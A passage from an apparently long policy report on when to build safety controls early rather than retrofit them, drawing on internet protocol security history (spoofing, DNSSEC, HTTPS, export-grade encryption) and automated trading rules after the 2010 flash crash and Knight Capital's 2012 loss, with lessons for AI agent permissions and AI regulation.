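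This is good evidence against a universal rule, but it doesn't show that retrofits are cheap. The data end before customers received the software, so they don't cover the stage when an installed base builds up. At workshops in an earlier study, engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that fixing a defect after delivery of a large project cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, as fixing it early, though they didn't publish the underlying data. The 171 projects were also fairly small, with medians of six people and about two months. All of them used a disciplined development method that came from the employer of two of the researchers.

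Fixing a defect is also different from adding a control. Menzies and colleagues accept that a bad early decision about a system's basic architecture may still be too expensive to change. An agent's permissions can involve such a decision, because they affect how the agent connects to every other system. Adding a missing check to one payment function is more like the repairs in the study. The study found a ratio of about 2.5 for requirements errors caught when developers combined the code. In the worked example, if evidence is certain, a ratio of 2.5 would make waiting slightly cheaper than building the control now, while a ratio of 117 would make waiting about 24 times as expensive.

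Coding agents, which write and change software with little human help, could make retrofits cheaper. They seem most likely to help when one company owns all the code and can test the result. *AgentBound* already automates part of retrofitting by generating access policies for existing tool servers. Such tools can help less when a supplier refuses to change its system or when staff have built their routines around an agent with broad access.

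Cheaper programming isn't necessarily a reason to wait, either. If coding agents halve the cost of every control, early or late, a retrofit still costs five times as much as building early. In the worked example, building now would then cost 5 and waiting would cost 13.5, so the case for acting early would be stronger than before. If coding agents make only the retrofit cheaper, so that it costs the same as building early, waiting would still cost 11.4, compared with 10 for building now, because the company would still miss the evidence 30% of the time.

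### How quickly should society adopt AI?

Economists have recently extended the company's question to a whole economy, asking how fast it should adopt AI when nobody knows how harmful AI will be. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend adopting it slowly. Gans comes closer to recommending fast adoption, and most of the disagreement comes from one assumption about how people learn.

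Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and some sectors that have switched won't be able to go back. Nobody knows at first whether the disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely.

In their numerical illustration, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance would fall to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Half of the sectors that have adopted the new technology can't switch back, and the damage in each sector is between one and five times its output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the best policy takes about 40 years to bring the new technology to every sector, starting with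 those where it could do the least damage.

If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, the best policy takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement slows adoption here because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay gives up relatively little. But when the possible damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

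Companies in the model adopt too quickly because they don't pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose the company in the worked example bears only a quarter of any damage. Its expected cost from waiting is then 6, less than the price of building the control at the start, so it waits. If evidence arrives, it still won't spend 50 on a retrofit, because the later damage would cost it only 25. The total expected cost, including the damage others bear, is 24, more than twice the price of building the control at the start.

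Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a tax on using the technology, ideally set separately for each sector. If that isn't practical, regulators could let low-risk sectors adopt freely and make high-risk ones wait. In a separate paper, Gans finds that tools that apply after harm occurs, particularly legal liability, often work better than restrictions imposed beforehand. Liability would also make the company in the example more willing to pay for the retrofit.

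Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning". In his own model, people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes them more likely to discover it.

The difference is easier to see with invented numbers in Gans's model. AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it also does 35 of damage in each. Using it everywhere in the first period loses 0.5 on average, so a cautious regulator might refuse. But full use reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, the regulator stops it, and if it isn't, society gains 10 in the second period. That 70% chance of gaining 10 adds an expected 7, for a total gain of 6.5, ignoring discounting.

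Full use in the first period works only if the regulator can later stop it. If adoption is permanent, it loses 1 on average over the two periods. The best choice is then to start at a little under half of full use and expand if no harm appears. In Gans's model, permanence makes an optimistic regulator more cautious, while a mildly pessimistic one may still want a limited start to learn. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* made a related point about genetically modified organisms: the usual argument for delay can fail if only an irreversible commitment produces new information.

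Neither assumption about learning fits every harm. Tests with child-sized dummies could have revealed the danger of forceful airbags before they went on sale. Gans accepts that screening before release works for products such as medicines, but he thinks it works less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. For example, a short trial of AI in a school may show that it makes assessment harder without showing how students will learn once they are used to it.

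The papers' practical recommendations differ less than their models do. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people about the risks, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether to release an AI system immediately or test it in a restricted setting. After a test, the regulator would either release the system or withdraw it. They find that taxes alone won't produce the best result, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one believes.

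Gans's model assumes that full use is certain to reveal the harm, so his case for learning through use is weaker if people can't see the harm when it happens. If full use revealed the harm only half the time, the expected gain in the example would fall from 6.5 to 2.75. If it never did, society would have an expected loss of 1. The attacker in the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement example left logs that looked normal, so a company could use a similar agent widely for a long time and learn very little about the danger.

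## The internet: authentication and encryption added late, 1981 to 2026

In 1981, engineers specified the internet's basic protocols, the rules computers use to exchange data, but left out most checks on who was sending what. A researcher described the first serious weakness in 1985, while the network was still small, yet most of the repairs remain incomplete in 2026. The main success is website encryption, which spread slowly for about 15 years and then reached almost the whole web in the next five.

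### What the early protocols did not check

Computers on the internet send data in packets. The Internet Protocol (IP) gets each packet to its destination, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts the packets in order and replaces lost ones. Neither they nor the systems built around them checked the following:

- Who sent a packet. The sending computer writes its own address on each packet, as a person writes a return address on an envelope, and it can write a false one.
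- Who may announce a route. The internet consists of many separate networks. Each tells its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and they pass this on. A network that announces someone else's addresses can receive their traffic.
- Whether a name lookup is genuine. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. A computer that looked up a name had no reliable way to tell a real answer from a forged one.

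Leaving out authentication and encryption was sensible in the 1970s. Most users were academics who trusted each other, and public access from home seemed implausible, according to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), a history written to draw lessons for AI agent protocols.

The small network was also easy to change, and no later change to the internet has been as quick or as complete as its move to TCP/IP. On 1 January 1983 the ARPANET, the US military research network from which the internet grew, permanently switched off its original protocol, and every computer on it had to use TCP/IP from that day.

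### Warnings from 1985 to 1995

In a Bell Labs report in February 1985, Robert Morris described the first serious weakness. At the time, some computers kept a list of trusted machines and let them in without a password, identifying them only by the address on their packets.

A false address alone wasn't enough to get in. When a computer asks to open a TCP connection, the server replies with a number, and the computer has to send that number back. The reply goes to the address on the packet, so an impostor never sees it. But servers running the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system chose predictable numbers, which made this attack possible:

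1. The attacker opens an ordinary connection to the server and notes its number.
2. The attacker asks for a second connection, using a trusted machine's address.
3. The server sends a new number to the trusted machine, which is switched off or which the attacker has flooded with other requests.
4. The attacker works out the new number, sends it back, and adds a command for the server to carry out.

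Steven Bellovin of AT&T generalised the attack in *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* (1989). He calculated that following the official TCP specification more closely would not stop it. The server's number would then rise 250,000 times a second, but an attacker who could time the reply to within 10 milliseconds would have only about 2,500 numbers to try. At five seconds per attempt, a break-in was likely within about two hours. Bellovin suggested generating the numbers with encryption, which would take little computation because a server needs only one per connection. He also warned that computers accepted routing messages without checking them.

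Bellovin had nearly finished the paper by November 1988, when Morris, by then a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. The Morris worm disabled more than 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those on the internet. It showed that the network could no longer rely on its users' good behaviour. But it spread largely through weak passwords and bugs in particular programs, so checking packet addresses would have done little to stop it. Bellovin left such bugs out of his paper because they were not flaws in the protocols themselves. An administrator can fix a bug on one machine, but changing a protocol means changing the computers at both ends. In *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*, written about 15 years later, he noted that this is especially hard when the new version has to work with systems already in use.

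Even after the worm, some people didn't want a more guarded network. Cornell's inquiry argued that scholars "should not have to build walls as high as the sky" to protect their privacy.

At the end of 1994, an intruder used Morris's number-guessing method to break into the computers of Tsutomu Shimomura, a security researcher. The following month, Bellovin pointed out in *More on the new CERT advisory* (1995) that the method was almost ten years old. Hardly anyone had acted on the evidence in that time.

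### HTTPS

The web's protocol, HTTP, had no encryption when it appeared in 1991. Anyone on the path between a reader and a website could read or alter the page. In the mid-1990s the browser company Netscape developed a way to encrypt connections. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body that writes most internet standards, adopted it. In 2000 the task force published a document describing how to use it with HTTP, a combination called HTTPS.

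To use HTTPS, a website needs a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust. The authority checks that the applicant controls the site's name, then signs a certificate linking that name to the site's encryption key. The browser verifies the certificate, agrees on a secret key with the site, and encrypts everything that follows.

HTTPS also makes up for some of the checks missing from routing and name lookup. A forged route or name lookup can still send a browser to the wrong computer, but that computer normally can't produce a valid certificate for the site. But attackers have sometimes diverted traffic to trick a certificate authority into issuing them one.

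Engineers could add HTTPS without redesigning the underlying network, but it still required new browsers, new servers and a worldwide system of certificate authorities, as Raskar, Chari and colleagues point out in *Upgrade or Switch* (2025). As late as 2017, half of the most popular websites used unencrypted HTTP by default.

The share of page loads using HTTPS was higher than the share of sites, because people visit a few large sites far more than the rest. In Google's Chrome browser, it rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, *HTTPS by default*, 2025). Much of the remainder is traffic to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Many networks reuse the same private addresses, so a certificate authority can't establish who owns one. On public sites alone, the share was 97% or more on the main desktop systems and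 Android. *Securing the Web with HTTPS-Enforced* (2026) cites 92.1% of web visits, from a separate measurement.

### DNSSEC

DNSSEC, whose current form dates from 2005, lets a computer check that the answer to a name lookup is genuine. The owner of example.com signs its DNS records. The operator of .com vouches for the owner's key, and the operator of the DNS root, the top of the directory, vouches for .com's key. A resolver, the server that looks up names for users, can follow these signatures down from the root and reject a forged answer.

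Domain owners must sign their records, and resolvers must validate the signatures. Signing is still at single-digit rates, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Validation is more common. Measurements by APNIC, which distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, suggested that about a third of users used validating resolvers in 2024.

*Securing the Web with HSTS-Enforced* reports that all 2,820 accredited companies that sell domain names support DNSSEC, as do 93.7% of top-level domains such as .com, so lack of industry support isn't the obstacle. But signing is risky, because if a domain owner lets a signature expire, resolvers that check signatures treat the real records as forged, and their users can't reach the site.

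### Route-origin checks

Networks exchange routes using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). In the 1990s a small internet provider mistakenly announced that it had the best routes to most of the internet. Even after it powered down its router, the world's routing tables took more than four hours to settle. By 2004 spammers were doing something similar on purpose. They took over a block of addresses, sent email, and gave the addresses back before anyone could trace the spammers.

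The main repair is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), standardised in 2012. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record naming the network that may announce that block. Other networks can compare each announcement with the record and drop any that don't match. Coverage recently reached about half of routes.

This figure doesn't show how many networks drop bad announcements, which is harder to measure because it happens inside each network's routers. The check also covers only the origin of a route, so an attacker can falsely claim a short path to the rightful network and the announcement will still match the record. Bellovin saw in 1989 that a network can verify which neighbour sent it a route, but that someone further away may have deceived that neighbour.

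### IPv6 as a comparison

IPv6, a newer version of the Internet Protocol, was standardised in 1998, mainly to provide more addresses than the 4.3 billion or so available in IPv4. It is a useful comparison because it has also spread slowly, even though security isn't the main reason to adopt it.

A computer that has only IPv6 can't talk directly to one that has only IPv4, so early adopters had to run both, paying for the new system without being able to retire the old one. According to Ford (2026), the share of users reaching Google over IPv6 passed half for the first time on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%. Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services* reports that the share stayed above half only briefly and that APNIC's own estimate is 43%. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) reports that adoption is very uneven around the world.

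Estimates of IPv6 use also depend on what is measured. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026), the network engineer Randy Bush objected that Google's figure mostly reflects people watching YouTube. IPv6 carried only about 10% of the traffic at a large exchange in Seattle where networks pass traffic to each other.

The table shows roughly how long each change took to reach half of whatever people usually measure for it.

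| Change | Standardised | Measure | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | Page loads in Chrome | About 16 |
| DNSSEC signing | 2005 | Domains | Still under 10% after 21 years |
| Route-origin records | 2012 | Routes | About 12 |
| IPv6 | 1998 | Google users | 28 |

### Why going first doesn't pay

DNSSEC has a starting problem. Signing protects only visitors whose resolvers validate signatures, and validating helps only with domains that someone has signed.

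Suppose, with invented numbers, that signing places a burden of 4 on a website and would bring a benefit of 10 if every resolver validated, and that the same numbers apply to a resolver operator deciding whether to validate. Each side's net gain from adopting is then 10 times the share of the other side that has adopted, minus 4.

| Share of the other side that has adopted | Gain from adopting |
|---|---|
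| 0% | −4 |
| 10% | −3 |
| 40% | 0 |
| 70% | 3 |
| 100% | 6 |

Each adopter would gain 6 if everyone adopted, but the first would lose 4. A website still loses slightly by signing when a third of users are behind validating resolvers, and a resolver operator loses 3.5 by validating when 5% of domains are signed. Validation has probably spread further than signing because a few large companies run resolvers for millions of people, and each can turn it on for all its users.

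In this example, adoption becomes worthwhile once 40% of the other side has joined, so a temporary subsidy or mandate could be enough to reach that threshold. Some controls have no such threshold. An internet provider can stop its customers from sending packets with false addresses, but this mostly protects other providers' customers. Suppose this filtering costs the provider 2 and prevents 10 of harm, only 1 of which would have fallen on the provider. The provider loses 1 no matter how many others filter. In 2004 Bellovin complained that too few providers filtered, although it was already recommended practice.

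HTTPS avoided DNSSEC's starting problem because almost every browser supported it by 2000, so a website that turned it on immediately protected nearly all its visitors. The decision depended mainly on how much the website valued encryption and how much it cost. At the same cost of 4, a bank that valued encryption at 10 would adopt it, but a hobby site that valued it at 1 wouldn't. If the cost fell to 0.5, the hobby site would adopt it too.

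### What finally spread HTTPS

Encrypting a website did become cheaper and easier. Owners used to have to buy a certificate, prove they controlled the site, install the certificate by hand, and repeat the process whenever it expired. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that began issuing certificates publicly in late 2015, made them free and automated the process. Software on the server proves control of the site, then installs and renews the certificate.

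Browser makers meanwhile discouraged the use of unencrypted sites. Chrome began labelling some of them "Not Secure" in 2017 and all of them in 2018. Mandates also helped spread encryption. Payment card companies had long required it for online payments, and the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

These changes overlapped, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance also gave companies a reason to encrypt. The federal mandate covered only a small part of the web, so free certificates and browser warnings probably did more. They also supported each other, since warning people away from small websites would have been harder to justify if the owners had needed to pay for a certificate.

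As a gatekeeper, Google could tighten the requirement as adoption rose, much as regulators had raised the minimum share of railway cars with power brakes. In October 2026, Chrome began asking all users by default for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site. In *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain why the "Not Secure" label wasn't enough. People often overlooked it, and it appeared only after the connection had exposed their data. It never appeared when an unencrypted page immediately redirected them to an encrypted one, even though a single unencrypted connection is enough for an attacker.

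Google introduced the stricter setting more carefully than the US government did the ignition interlock. It offered the setting as an option in 2022 and later tested it as the default for a small percentage of users. Thompson and colleagues at Chrome reported that the median user saw less than one warning a week and 95% saw fewer than three. The browser doesn't keep warning people about an unencrypted site they visit regularly, and anyone can turn the setting off.

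### Did anyone miss a chance to secure the internet?

California's governor asked Bommasani, Singer and colleagues for advice on AI policy, and they used the internet as a warning. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), they argue that its early designs, made for a small, trusted community, locked in security flaws, and that policymakers missed an opportunity to fix them. They cite a 1976 article on computer crime, then the Morris worm, and write that researchers had found the underlying weaknesses "decades earlier".

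The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, criticized this account in a review of the report's draft. It noted that in 1975 there was no Internet Protocol, no personal computer and no reason to expect a global public network. It argued that regulators would mostly have guessed wrong about the problems, and that their rules would have protected the telephone monopoly. The reviewers think people can foresee a technology's effects at most three or four years ahead, so they have to deal with problems as they appear.

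The dates support the critics on the 1970s. Even the ARPANET didn't exist in 1968, two decades before the worm. The 1976 article counted 339 computer crimes with an average loss of $544,000, but it described a weakness in operating systems, not in network protocols. The worm is also poor evidence about protocols, since it relied mainly on software bugs.

The critics are less convincing when they conclude that no opportunity ever existed, because engineers knew about important weaknesses for several years while the internet was still small. Morris had described a specific flaw by 1985, and Bellovin had published a list of flaws with possible defences by April 1989. Judging by the worm's toll, the internet had only about 60,000 computers in late 1988. The first version of BGP came out in June 1989 and still didn't check who was entitled to announce a route. HTTP followed in 1991 without encryption.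 The US government didn't fully lift its limits on commercial traffic until 1995.

Engineers couldn't have fixed everything. In 1989 Bellovin described encryption equipment as expensive, often slow and hard to manage. He recommended a well-known method for computers to prove their identities, but in 1996 researchers found a flaw in a version of it. In 2004 he still called defence against routing attacks a research problem. A complete security design from 1989 would probably have contained serious mistakes. But engineers could have made TCP's sequence numbers unpredictable, stopped treating an address as proof of identity, and blocked many packets with false addresses. These measures would have taken fairly little work, and the attacks they addressed had already been described.

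The critics also point to Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival to TCP/IP that international standards bodies developed in the 1980s. OSI had the support of the European Community, national telephone administrations, IBM and other large manufacturers. Its committees tried to write complete specifications before anyone had working software. Satisfying competing interests made the specifications so complex that different manufacturers' products had trouble working together. By the early 1990s, many of the committees were using email over TCP/IP to do their work.

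OSI's failure is a good reason not to design an entire network by committee, but it is much weaker evidence against adding a few security requirements to protocols that already work. Security also wasn't why OSI failed. The certificates that HTTPS uses to authenticate websites still follow X.509, a format that came from OSI.

Nobody has produced a good estimate of what the delay cost. Bommasani and colleagues put it at "millions of dollars annually", but also cite consumer losses of 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP. For the US, even the low end of that range is more than $250 billion a year. Neither figure isolates the harm from missing protocol checks, and better protocols wouldn't have prevented the many online crimes that rely on stolen passwords, faulty software or deceived people.

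### Export-grade encryption

The US government did control encryption early, in the 1990s, but the control later endangered the people it was supposed to protect. Officials worried that foreign governments and criminals would use strong encryption to hide from American intelligence agencies, so they restricted its export. Software companies made weaker versions of their products for foreign customers. These typically encrypted data with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values, and often used 512-bit RSA keys to set up the connection. Servers had to support both strong and weak encryption to communicate with either kind of browser.

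The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but the weak modes stayed in the software. Removing them seemed to offer little benefit, and it risked cutting off people with old browsers.

In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server changed the browser's opening message to request weak, export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug, even though they hadn't requested it. The attacker could break the key within hours using about $100 of rented computing power, then use it to read or alter the traffic. More than a third of HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates still supported export-grade encryption.

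Two months later another group published Logjam, a similar attack on a different way of setting up keys. It didn't need a browser bug, and about 8% of the million most popular domains were vulnerable.

Researchers demonstrated both attacks, but there is little public evidence that criminals used them. The attacks still put people at risk, including Americans visiting American websites, whom the export limits were never meant to affect. The limits applied to the web for less than a decade, but the weakness they left was still there 15 years after their repeal. Browser makers and server operators could have removed the weak modes at any time since 2000, and they began doing so within weeks of the attacks becoming public.

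### Changing the encryption itself

Encryption methods also become less secure over time, and how easily one can be replaced depends heavily on who controls the systems that use it. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to new encryption methods that should also resist quantum computers. Its notice, quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), refers to recent discoveries by leading AI companies that affect the security of some current systems. Officials saw no immediate threat, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The urgency surprised Schneier, who pointed out that the replacement methods are relatively new. Operators may have to switch again if one of them proves flawed, which is why Otto treats the ability to change methods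 as the real measure of readiness.

A day after the notice, Google announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authority keys based on P-256, a widely used method for digital signatures. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) tells affected websites to get new certificates by then, because visitors will otherwise see a full-page warning. That gives websites about fifteen weeks, which is realistic partly because work over the previous decade made certificates easy to replace.

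This will be harder for other systems. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, found that 16 of the 19 top-level keys behind caller ID in the United States use P-256, as do 21 of the 24 current ones behind mobile driver's licences. American phone companies sign each call so that the receiving company can check the number. The only signature method that the standard requires every company to support uses P-256. New certificates therefore won't help until every phone company can create and check a second kind of signature, and the P-256 keys at the top don't expire until 2035 or later. The organisation that manages the DNS root plans to create the root's first P-256 key on 30 April 2027, about six weeks after Chrome's deadline.

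## Automated trading: limits added after the crash of 2010

By 2010, software was placing most orders on American stock exchanges. Like today's AI agents, it acted on its own, often with large sums of money, and faster than anyone could step in. Many of these programs sent orders to the exchanges without any check by the broker legally responsible for those orders.

Regulators acted quickly on automated trading compared with railways or the internet. After a crash in May 2010, the first new limits took five weeks and the main rule for brokers took 14 months. But a year after that rule applied, a large broker that believed it was complying lost more than $460 million because of a 45-minute fault.

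### "Naked" market access

A fund usually trades on an exchange through a broker, which is responsible for every order sent to the exchange under its identifier. Normally the fund's orders pass through the broker's systems, which can check them. Under an arrangement called sponsored access, the fund uses the broker's identifier but sends orders straight to the exchange. People called this "naked" access if nothing checked the orders on the way.

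The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, banned naked access in November 2010. Its chairman, Mary Schapiro, compared the practice to lending a car to a friend who has no licence and letting him drive alone (SEC, 2010).

Brokers had allowed naked access because customers wanted speed. Some traders competed over thousandths or even millionths of a second, and checking orders takes time. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which sets out the rule and the reasons for it, adds that customers could also keep their strategies confidential and pay less. Brokers gained too, because their customers' trades counted towards the volume discounts that exchanges offered. Some brokers refused to offer naked access because of the risk, but the SEC worried that competition would force them to. By one estimate, naked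 access accounted for 38% of American share trading in late 2009.

Evidence of the danger existed before the crash. In September 2008, mistaken orders from a single firm briefly pushed Google's shares down by as much as 93%. The SEC also worked through an example in which a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC proposed its ban in January 2010, more than three months before the crash.

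### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This account comes from the joint report of the SEC and the futures regulator, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*.

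Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb, because high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within moments, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, according to the report as quoted in Varma's *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that the extra volume made the fund's program sell faster. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

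At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had built in such pauses to stop a chain of automatic sales from pushing the price outside a set range. During a pause, traders can add, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets the price at which trading restarts. After this pause, the price steadied and began to recover, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

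The stock exchanges had no equivalent, and many shares kept falling after the futures began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

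In testimony that month, CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, credited its pause with helping the recovery. The contrast with shares is reasonably good evidence for this, and the official report also concluded that the pause had worked, though CME had an obvious interest in that conclusion and the timing could have been partly luck. It is also hard to see what else would have made the software stop. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders didn't change their pattern of trading as prices collapsed. High-frequency and other short-term traders together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

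The cause of the crash is still disputed. Varma points out that traders desperate to get rid of contracts wouldn't have bought 200 more. Regulators didn't have to settle the dispute before acting, because a pause works the same way whatever started the fall.

### The new controls

| Control | What it does | Applied from | Months after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-share pauses | Stop trading in a share for five minutes if it moves 10% within five minutes | June 2010 | 1 |
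| Market access rule | Makes brokers check orders before they reach an exchange | July 2011, some parts November | 14 to 19 |
| Price bands | Block trades too far from a share's recent average price | April 2013 | 35 |
| European cancel-all function | Lets a trading firm cancel all its waiting orders at once | January 2018 | 92 |

The SEC approved the single-share pauses for S&P 500 companies 35 days after the crash, and in September extended them to about 1,000 large companies and some funds (SEC, 2010). Their weakness was that a mistaken trade could set off a pause, as happened with the Washington Post Company's shares on 16 June, within a week of the launch.

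Price bands, which replaced the pauses, prevent the mistaken trade instead. The exchange's software continually calculates a share's average price over the last five minutes, as Posner explains in *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*. The band extends 5% either side of that average for the most heavily traded shares and 10% for others, according to Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC approves new circuit breakers to control market volatility* (2012). If one of the most heavily traded shares has averaged $40, it can trade only between $38 and $42, so a mistaken order to sell at $20 can't push the price below $38. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

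The market access rule, formally Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's software must reject it in any of these cases:

- It would take the customer over a credit limit, or the broker over a limit on its own capital.
- Its price or size is unreasonable.
- It appears to duplicate another order.

With few exceptions, the broker has to control these checks itself and can't rely on the customer's assurances. It must also review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

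This rule probably wouldn't have prevented the crash. The fund sold deliberately, and it sold futures, which the rule doesn't cover. The rule was better suited to accidents like the one with Google's shares.

MiFID II, the European Union's revised law on financial markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse trades that have already happened, and faulty software may keep sending new orders unless someone also disconnects it.

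### Why the changes came quickly

Every order for a listed share has to pass through a broker and then an exchange or similar trading system, so either can block it. The SEC estimated that its rule would affect about 1,375 brokers. Once the brokers and exchanges had changed their systems, the limits covered every trader, including those running old software. The signing of internet domain names, by contrast, depends on persuading millions of separate owners to adopt it.

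The work was also fairly small. The SEC thought that most brokers already had many of the necessary checks. It estimated that upgrading a system would take about two weeks and building one from scratch about three months. For all 1,375 brokers, it put the cost at about $70 million to start and $65 million a year after that. Two firms thought this was far too low and expected outside suppliers to charge more than $1 million or $2 million a year. One SEC example assumed that 5% of brokers, or 69, would need a new system. Even at $2 million a year each, the total would be $138 million a year.

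The SEC's rule solved the competitive problem by setting a common deadline. A broker that added checks on its own would have slowed its customers down and might have lost them to a rival. Exchanges had the same problem. Nasdaq had filed its own rule on sponsored access in 2008, but the SEC approved it only in January 2010, and Nasdaq then postponed it for almost a year. The SEC accepted that its own rule would make trading somewhat slower and more expensive for everyone.

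The SEC's existing legal power to act also mattered. The European Union had to pass new legislation, which it did in 2014, and the cancel-all requirement didn't apply until 2018.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of American share trading. On 1 August 2012, a fault in the software that sent its orders to exchanges cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened:

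1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The feature split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares. Power Peg could no longer tell when to stop, but nobody tested it again.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old switch for Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
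4. On 1 August, customers' orders turned on the switch. Seven servers ran the new code. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders without stopping.

Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight had several chances to stop the faulty trading. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw the positions growing but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect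 a faulty system.

The market access rule had applied in full for eight months, and most of it for over a year. Knight had some of the required controls, but they were in the wrong place or couldn't stop an order.

| What the rule required | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Rejection of mistaken or duplicate orders | Checks at earlier stages, but none comparing the orders that left the final system with those that entered it |
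| Automatic rejection of orders above a firm-wide capital limit | A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, with no link to anything that could block orders |
| Regular reviews of whether the controls worked | Reviews that didn't consider a fault in the final system |
| The chief executive's certificate that the controls complied | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

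The lack of an automatic block tied to the $2 million limit probably mattered most. Knight's unwanted positions grew by almost $150 million a minute on average, so they would have passed the limit in about a second, and a block could have stopped the orders almost immediately. Knight relied instead on employees watching a screen that didn't display the limits, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy. The European cancel-all function would have helped little by itself, because the damage came from completed trades and a constant supply of new orders.

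Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls before the 2011 deadline and concluded that they met the rule. The staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, which couldn't reveal a missing one. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that problem without considering whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

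In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). That was less than 3% of what Knight had lost from the fault. The loss would have covered the SEC's estimate of the starting cost for all 1,375 brokers, plus about six years of upkeep. Knight had a strong financial reason to install a working limit, so cost doesn't easily explain its failure to do so. A more likely explanation is that nobody outside the firm had tested its controls. The fire wraps that nuclear plants bought had the same weakness.

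### Did the rules reduce later failures?

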